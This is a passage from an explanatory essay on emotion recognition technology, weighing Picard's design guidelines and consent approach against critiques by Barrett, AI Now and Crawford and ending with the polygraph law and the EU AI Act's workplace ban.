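Several of the guidelines concern calibration, which means adjusting a system to the people and settings it will be used with. Developers should train it on data that represent those people, report results separately for relevant groups, account for individual differences, and let users correct it. The system should also detect when conditions differ from those in training. A model trained on young adults sitting still and facing the camera may fail with an older person who is walking.

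Another recommendation is to report what a system detects instead of what it infers. A photo-indexing program could use the label "downturned mouth" instead of "sad person", and a car could report closed eyes instead of drowsiness. If a developer can't avoid an emotion word, "perceived sadness" at least shows that the label is an annotator's view. A stress app could tell its user that something in her body has changed and let her work out why.

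This is close to Barrett's own advice to distinguish movements from emotions. However, a customer can still treat a downturned mouth as sadness, even under a more modest label. Hernandez and colleagues acknowledge that companies often supply emotion recognition as a component for other companies' products, so the experts who know its limits usually have no direct control over its use.

The guidelines also show some engagement between Picard and the critics. Hernandez and colleagues cite AI Now's 2019 report among the calls for regulation, and they thank Kate Crawford for reviewing the manuscript and giving helpful comments, though that doesn't mean she endorsed the result.

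### Affectiva's response to the review

El Kaliouby, then Affectiva's chief executive, responded to Barrett's review in The Verge's *AI ‘emotion recognition’ can’t be trusted*, calling the review "much in alignment" with the company's work. She said Affectiva, too, disliked the industry's fixation on six basic emotions and a one-to-one mapping from expressions to feelings.

She gave an example in a Washington Post story that the Daily Herald also ran, as *'Emotion detection' AI is a $20B industry*. A client had complained that the software produced no useful results when it analyzed reactions to advertisements in China. The software had trouble with a subtle politeness smile that many viewers showed, so Affectiva added benchmarks for particular cultures. El Kaliouby also admitted that "we're not there yet as an industry", and said that clients often asked for the six basic emotions and weren't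 interested in a fuller analysis.

That last admission explains much about the company's products. In its brochure for the CES 2025 technology show, Affectiva (2024) offered more than 20 classifiers of facial expression and nine emotional states. The demonstration displayed "Brow Furrow", "Mouth Open" and "Downturned Mouth", the kind of label that Hernandez and colleagues recommend, alongside "Joy" and "Disgust".

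The cultural benchmarks partly address the complaint about generalizability, but neither they nor the increase from six states to nine shows that a person whose face is labelled "Joy" is joyful. The brochure invites visitors to make different faces at the screen and promises to capture "how you are emotionally reacting in real time", but someone who scrunches up her nose to test a camera is not disgusted. The marketing contradicts both the guidelines and el Kaliouby's reply of five years earlier. Picard had left the company long before, so the wording is evidence about the product and not about her views.

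### Whether more signals solve the problem

Barrett and Picard largely agree on how emotion might be measured more accurately. The review recommended following individuals through many situations with many measures at once, and Barrett told The Verge that she "absolutely" believed more accurate measurement was possible. But in an interview quoted in *When they say an AI machine can read your face* (2020), she said she knew of no technology that could read emotions in faces, voices "or anything else".

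Extra signals help if they bring independent evidence. In the earlier example of an office where people are angry 5% of the time, a scowl was five times as common in angry moments as in others, and meant anger 21% of the time. Suppose a wristband also detects a racing heart, and that this is three times as common in angry moments. If the two signs are independent apart from their link to anger, their strengths multiply:

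odds of anger = (5/95) × 5 × 3 ≈ 0.79

This corresponds to a probability of about 44%. Suppose instead that a tight deadline makes calm people scowl and their hearts race, so that a racing heart is equally common among scowling workers who are angry and those who aren't. The wristband then adds no information about anger, and the probability stays at 21%. These numbers are invented, but the problem applies to any combination of signals, because effort, pain and excitement can affect the face, voice and pulse together.

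Body signals may be hard to fake, but it doesn't follow that they are more reliable for recognizing emotion. Researchers often defend them on this ground. *Emotion Recognition from Physiological Signals Using Machine Learning Algorithms* (2026), a laboratory study of heart and skin signals, argues that such signals are more reliable because they are less subject to voluntary control. However, Barrett's review found that skin conductance and other body signals do not reliably distinguish emotions. This problem can arise even when people aren't hiding what they feel.

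In *Take it Personally*, Kunc, Kazienko and Saganowski (2026) ran a more demanding test outside the laboratory, using smartwatches that measure the pulse with light. They first trained a model on more than two million ten-second recordings from the daily lives of 22 people, without emotion labels, so that it could learn the general patterns of a pulse signal. They then tested it on 24 other people, who had answered a question on their phones about whether they had felt an intense emotion a certain number of minutes earlier. The model only had to separate "yes" from "no" in 3,066 answers, without naming the emotion.

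As a check, the researchers first had the model recognize people's physical activity. It performed almost five times as well as the baselines on people it had never seen, so it had learned something real about the pulse. But when recognizing intense emotion in new people, it could not beat even naive baselines, the crude guesses that any useful system should outperform.

The test was hard because some of the "no" answers probably came from moments that looked emotional. An earlier program had triggered many of the phone questions when it estimated from the person's bodily signals that an intense emotion was likely. The model also had only pulse data, with no information about where people were, who they were with or what they were doing. The result is evidence against a general emotion detector based on pulse, but it doesn't show what a system with rich context could do.

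The model performed better when its training included data from the person it was later tested on. The researchers split each person's record by date, used the first 30% of days for training, and tested on the last half. They found that personal data contributed more than general training on other people. An experiment described in Picard's 2003 paper, which used weeks of recordings from one person, had also suggested that personal data helps. Under the 2021 guidelines, developers should allow for such customization. *Emotion Recognition with Minimal Wearable Sensing* (2025), which draws on recordings from 1,157 people, also describes generalization to new people as a persistent challenge.

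Kunc and colleagues also explain why laboratory results can look so much better. Many datasets base their labels on the stimulus, so everyone who watched a sad film is labeled sad. A model can then score well by recognizing the film's effect on the body, whatever the viewer felt. Context allows a similar shortcut, since a system with the information that someone is at a funeral can report sadness without analyzing the person. That report will often be correct, but not for a guest who feels relieved.

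Context brings software closer to human judgment. In the study of actors' photographs that Barrett worked on, people changed their ratings once they could read the scenario. Software given the scenario could presumably learn to do the same, which would improve its predictions of what an observer would say. To predict what the person herself would say, the software needs her own reports, which have the faults that Hernandez and colleagues list. A woman who wears a watch for several weeks and answers questions on it might get a system that fits her reasonably well, and she can overrule it when it is wrong. A recruiter who meets a candidate for half an hour has neither weeks of data nor the candidate's corrections.

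## Bans, consent and the law: AI Now, Crawford and Picard

In the first recommendation of its *2019 AI Now Report*, published in December 2019, the AI Now Institute called on regulators to ban affect recognition "in important decisions that impact people's lives and access to opportunities". Affect recognition is AI Now's term for technology claimed to detect emotions, personality, mental health and other inner states, mainly from faces. Its examples of important decisions were choosing whom to interview or hire, pricing insurance, and assessing patients' pain or students' performance at school. AI Now added, "Until then, AI companies should stop deploying it."

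The ban would not apply to a video game or an advertising test, because neither involves an important decision about a person. The request to companies has no such limit, and taken literally, it would have stopped Affectiva's advertising business too.

Meredith Whittaker, who co-founded AI Now with Crawford, thought research should continue. *Emotion AI Researchers Question Accuracy, Call For Regulation* (Curry, 2020) quotes her objection to the "unregulated, unvalidated, scientifically unfounded deployment" of commercial products, whose claims were already affecting people's access to resources. Her objection applies to Affectiva, the company Picard co-founded, but not to Picard's laboratory. Research and deployment are hard to separate in Picard's case, because advertising customers paid for the recordings that Affectiva needed to make its software accurate.

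### The argument for a ban

AI Now's argument is partly about the science, which its writers criticized with varying severity. They referred to "contested scientific foundations" in their recommendation, but wrote in the same report's summary that affect recognition has "no sound scientific basis". A year earlier, in *AI Now Report 2018*, Whittaker, Crawford and colleagues (2018) had used the harsher phrase "debunked pseudoscience". Barrett's review supports the mildest of these criticisms, since it found that nobody had shown the inference to work. That criticism is enough for AI Now's argument, because an employer who wants to reject people based on a measurement should first have to show that it measures something.

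The rest of the argument is about power. AI Now's main example was HireVue, which sold video interviews to employers such as Hilton and Unilever and offered to analyze candidates' facial movements, voices and speech. According to a Reuters story on NDTV, HireVue did not disclose the scores to candidates, so someone marked down for scowling in concentration could not find out or dispute it. The same story says AI Now made this its top priority because the science didn't justify the technology and there was still time to prevent its widespread adoption.

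HireVue's spokeswoman replied that the technology helped to remove "very significant human bias" from hiring. This is a serious point, because interviewers also judge faces, and nobody tests how accurate their judgments are. But whether the software reduces bias depends on what it learns. According to Crawford's *Artificial Intelligence Is Misreading Human Emotion* (2021), an article in The Atlantic adapted from *Atlas of AI*, HireVue compared applicants with an employer's top performers. If past managers had mostly hired and promoted one sort of person, the software could favor the same sort of applicant.

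Curry also reports that the data scientist Nuria Oliver suggested certifying these products instead, as governments certify food and medicines. That could work for a drowsiness alarm or a seizure detector, but a certifier would have no independent measure of anger to test a product against.

### Crawford's history of the method

In *Atlas of AI*, Crawford tries to explain how AI developers came to believe that people have a few universal emotions and that anyone can read them from a face. In the version of this account published in *The Atlantic*, she begins in 1967, when Ekman took flash cards of facial expressions to the Fore people of Okapa, in Papua New Guinea. He chose them because they had little contact with Westerners or mass media, so any expressions they recognized were probably universal. He had no training in their language or culture, the sessions with translators went badly,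 and he left frustrated. A large grant from what is now DARPA, the US military's research agency, paid for his first studies of universality. For these he used posed photographs, including some from the psychologist Silvan Tomkins, whose theory of innate emotions had inspired him. Tomkins had acknowledged that societies have different "dialects" of facial expression.

Crawford places this work in the tradition of physiognomy, the practice of judging character from the face. The Swiss pastor Johann Kaspar Lavater linked character to bone structure in the 18th century, and race scientists later measured skulls to support white supremacy. The French neurologist Duchenne used electric shocks to move the facial muscles of patients at a Paris asylum and photographed the results. Ekman admired Duchenne and also made photography central to his own experiments.

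Computer scientists then needed standard sets of faces. For one widely known set, the Karolinska Directed Emotional Faces, people posed expressions that matched Ekman's categories. Crawford finds it hard to look at such pictures without a sense of pantomime. She acknowledges that researchers later collected spontaneous expressions too, but argues that Ekman's approach lasted because "the theory fit what the tools could do" and engineers could automate it at scale.

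Crawford describes Affectiva as perhaps the largest start-up in the field, with expressions from more than 10 million people in 87 countries. Crowdworkers based mainly in Cairo labeled the videos by hand, so the labels reflect how people mostly in one city interpreted faces from around the world. Crawford mentions the company's origins at MIT but does not name Picard in the article, or discuss Picard's wearable sensors or warnings about reading faces.

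A method can be valid despite a tainted history. Karl Pearson, who gave his name to the standard correlation coefficient, was a eugenicist, and psychologists on both sides of this dispute rely on correlations. Military money also funded the early internet. The comparison with physiognomy is loose, too, because Lavater claimed to read permanent character from bone, while an emotion classifier is supposed to detect a passing state from moving muscles. The comparison better fits products like Faception's. In The Intercept's *Artificial Intelligence Experts Issue Urgent Warning Against Facial Scanning* (2018), Crawford and Whittaker cited the company's claim that it could detect terrorists from their faces.

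Crawford's best answer is that the flaw in the early experiments persists in the data. She cites the historian Ruth Leys, who considers Ekman's method circular. He assumed that certain posed photographs showed pure emotions, then took people's agreement about the photographs as evidence that the emotions were universal. A developer who trains software on posed faces and tests it on more posed faces makes the same mistake, and a high score won't reveal it. The history is therefore a good guide to where the error might be, but confirming it takes an experiment. Crawford's answer is weaker against a system trained on people's reports of their own feelings, and it doesn't apply to Picard's study of frustrated students, in which her group compared acted with real emotion.

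### Harm from errors and harm from accuracy

Most of Crawford's examples are of harm from errors. She cites a University of Maryland study in which some software rated Black faces as angrier and more contemptuous than white faces, even after the researcher controlled for how much people smiled. She also describes SPOT, an airport program that the US Transportation Security Administration developed using Ekman's techniques. It used 94 supposed signs of stress, fear or deception to pick out possible terrorists. Travelers could score higher if they were nervous under questioning or had bad past experiences with the police. Crawford writes that the program cost $900 million and that there is no evidence of clear successes. Ekman worries about how companies use his ideas. He wrote to some of them asking for evidence that their products worked, and got no reply.

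Better software might reduce these errors, but it would make another kind of harm worse. In her 2019 interview with Fridman, Picard gave the example of a viewer in China whose face shows skepticism. If software detects it correctly, the authorities can identify someone who disagrees with them but has never said so. A doubtful look may be enough for them to act on, even if they don't know exactly what the viewer feels.

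In 2018, Whittaker and colleagues had similarly argued that communities should have the right to reject facial and affect recognition. Given the dangers of continual mass surveillance, they said, public notice was not enough and there should be "a high threshold for any consent". This argument applies even if the software is accurate. The 2019 recommendation relies more on the contested science, so a company that proved its product accurate could claim that the main reason for the ban no longer applied.

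Evidence of errors may not stop governments from buying emotion recognition software. Vidushi Marda, a lawyer who has studied its use in China and regularly advises officials in India and the EU, told Tech Monitor that she has had to work harder than she expected to persuade them that it is flawed.

### Picard on consent

Picard's main safeguard against both kinds of harm is consent. On ACM ByteCast she said she had been "opposed from day one" to reading people's emotions without it. Her published work shows at least a long-standing interest in the issue. In *Affective Sensors, Privacy, and Ethical Contracts* (2004), Reynolds and Picard argued that designers make moral decisions when they choose which emotions a system will recognize, who can see the results and how they may be used. They proposed covering these choices in an "ethical contract" with the user. People whose system came with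 such a contract reported significantly more respect for their privacy than people without one. However, this measures how respected people felt, and a misleading contract might have the same effect.

Picard's group also pledged, in the MIT Media Lab's *Statement of Policy for Research Experiments*, to separate affective data from identifying information and to share data only under rules that require informed consent. Affectiva refused work that involved reading people's emotions without their consent. Picard has said that opting out should be as easy as opting in. She said on ByteCast that some very well-known companies do read emotions without consent, but she did not name them. She also said her group had held back from some research because it had no good way to prevent misuse.

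Picard described a project that shows the kind of use she favors. Doctors who treat people with substance use disorders had heard that they often looked judgmental, perhaps because they furrowed their brows in concentration at the end of a long day. They asked her group for a tool to help them practice looking as compassionate as they wanted to feel. The doctors chose to have their faces analyzed and benefit from the result, while a job applicant may neither choose the analysis nor benefit from it.

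Picard wants emotion recognition regulated by law rather than left to the good conduct of companies. She told Tech Monitor that laws should require fully informed consent, ban the technology in some circumstances and protect its use in others, such as helping autistic people interpret basic emotions. Os Keyes, a researcher in technology ethics, objected that this use has also inflated expectations of the technology. Picard thinks scientists like her, who would rather do science than policy, need to get involved because "the policymakers are clueless". She would extend the limits in the US law on lie detectors to emotion recognition, including in hiring.

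### What the polygraph law forbids

A polygraph records breathing, blood pressure, pulse and skin conductance while a person answers questions, and an examiner infers from the recording whether the person is lying. This is another reverse inference from body signals, and the examiner can mistake an honest person's fear of being disbelieved for guilt.

Under the Employee Polygraph Protection Act of 1988, most private employers in the United States may not require or ask an employee or applicant to take a lie detector test. They also may not use the results or punish someone for refusing. The law covers voice stress analyzers and similar devices too, but only when used to judge honesty. Software that rates an applicant's enthusiasm is not clearly covered, so Picard's proposal would probably need new legislation.

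The law has large exemptions. It does not apply to federal, state or local governments as employers, and it lets the federal government test some defense and intelligence contractors. Some security firms and drug companies may give polygraph tests to certain applicants. Other private employers may ask an employee to take one while investigating a specific loss, such as a theft, if she had access to the property and the employer reasonably suspects she was involved. Even then, she can refuse or stop the test, and the employer may not fire her solely because of the result or her refusal.

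Applying the same law to emotion recognition would keep most private recruiters from using it, but would not protect an applicant to a police department, a traveler at an airport or a viewer watched by the state. The law also prevents employees from signing away their rights in advance, which matters a great deal for Picard's position. If an employer isn't allowed to ask for a test, an applicant's agreement doesn't make it legal.

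### Consent when refusal is costly

In their 2021 guidelines, Hernandez, Picard and colleagues recommend that users and bystanders opt in before any measurement starts. Users should be able to explain in their own words what they are agreeing to, including how the developer will process, share and store their data. They should also be able to decline "without losing access to consequential opportunities". According to the paper, ordinary consent can fall short because people may not know, for example, that a camera can measure their heart rate, and because an employee may feel unable to refuse a manager, or a student a professor.

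Suppose an employer tells 100 applicants that software will score their faces and that anyone may decline, and ten do. If the recruiter can see who declined, she may wonder what they are hiding. Even if she doesn't, she has to compare 90 people who have scores with ten who don't. For applicants to refuse freely, the employer would have to conceal who declined and give them an equally good route to the job, and the applicants would have to believe it had done so. Someone who badly needs work would be sensible to doubt this and agree to be scored.

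Illinois has a consent law that falls short of this standard. Since 2020, employers there who want to use AI to analyze a video interview have had to notify the applicant, explain how the AI works and get consent first. But they don't have to offer another kind of interview to applicants who refuse. Applicants also have less choice when many employers use the same method. In South Korea, according to Scientific American's *Your Boss Wants to Spy on Your Inner Feelings*, AI interviews have become so common that job coaches often make clients practice for them.

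Hernandez and colleagues acknowledge that companies already use emotion recognition to select candidates and detect cheating in settings where "equitable power dynamics cannot be easily guaranteed". They suggest that the software could instead help interviewers conduct better interviews, or help exam supervisors direct their attention. They also recommend that a human expert review the predictions and take responsibility for the decision, but warn that experts may defer too much to a machine.

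These changes help only if the output stops affecting the decision. Keyes described to Tech Monitor a larger system that acts on any score above 65%. If emotion recognition raises someone's score from 64% to 66%, it has changed the outcome, even if it is only a small part of the system. A note that a candidate seems evasive may likewise influence an interviewer. If the software analyzed only the interviewer, as with Picard's doctors, the candidate would have much less to fear.

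### Where Picard and AI Now agree

In hiring, Picard's proposal comes close to AI Now's, because the polygraph law's limits would apply even to applicants who consented. She goes further here than her general emphasis on consent would suggest.

They differ more elsewhere. Picard would let companies test advertisements on willing viewers, while AI Now asked companies to stop deploying the technology until regulators had acted. Picard wants the law to safeguard health uses, but AI Now named pain assessment among the decisions it wanted the ban to cover. Yet in the same 2019 report, AI Now recommended that lawmakers require informed consent for any use of personal data in health-related AI, with a reasonable chance to withdraw. The dispute over health is mainly about whether a doctor should rely on an unproven reading of a patient's face. A patient's consent doesn't make the reading accurate,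 and Picard herself insists on higher accuracy where mistakes are dangerous, which would rule out many such products.

### Company withdrawals and the EU ban

Some companies cut back on emotion recognition before any law required them to. Crawford reports that HireVue dropped facial analysis in 2021 after criticism from scholars and civil rights groups, but continued to assess vocal tone. In June 2022 Microsoft announced that it would stop offering software that infers emotional states from faces, and gave existing customers a year to stop using it. Its reasons included the lack of scientific consensus on what emotions are. Microsoft kept the option of using the technology in an app for blind people. But Tech Monitor reports that Zoom announced plans to analyze how engaged people were during video calls, and that a start-up called EmotionTrac was offering to help law firms assess how jurors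 might react to their arguments.

The European Union went further with its AI Act, which since February 2, 2025 has prohibited the sale and use of AI systems that infer people's emotions at work or in education, except for medical or safety reasons. The ban covers only systems that use biometric data, such as faces, voices or heart rate, and not software that analyzes only the words of an email. Its stated reasons combine the two main parts of AI Now's argument. The legislators cited the imbalance of power at work and in education, and scientific shortcomings that they listed as "limited reliability, the lack of specificity and the limited generalisability", which are three of the four conditions in Barrett's review.

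The European Commission's guidelines of February 2025 explain that the workplace includes recruitment, so the ban protects applicants as well as employees. The ban has no exception for consent. It also prohibits schools from using such a system to infer whether students are interested or paying attention, a use that affective computing researchers have long hoped for. The safety exception is narrow, and an employer cannot rely on it to monitor staff for burnout.

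The Act's ban covers two of AI Now's four examples, hiring and schooling, but not insurance or pain assessment. The Act treats pain and fatigue as physical states, not emotions, so the ban doesn't cover systems that detect drowsy drivers either. Companies can still analyze viewers' reactions to advertisements. Outside work and education, the Act generally classes emotion recognition as high-risk and requires measures such as documentation and human oversight instead of banning it.

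In late 2026 the ban remains in force, but most of those high-risk duties do not yet apply. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment to the Act, postponed them to December 2027 and August 2028, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). A company that breaks the ban risks a fine of up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. National authorities handle most enforcement, and many member states missed the August 2025 deadline for appointing them. The authorities also have to find out that an employer is using the software, and an applicant who never learns that it scored her face has no reason to complain. Nazanin Andalibi, a professor at the University of Michigan, told Tech Monitor that failures are often invisible both to the people whose emotions a system analyzes and to the people who use it.
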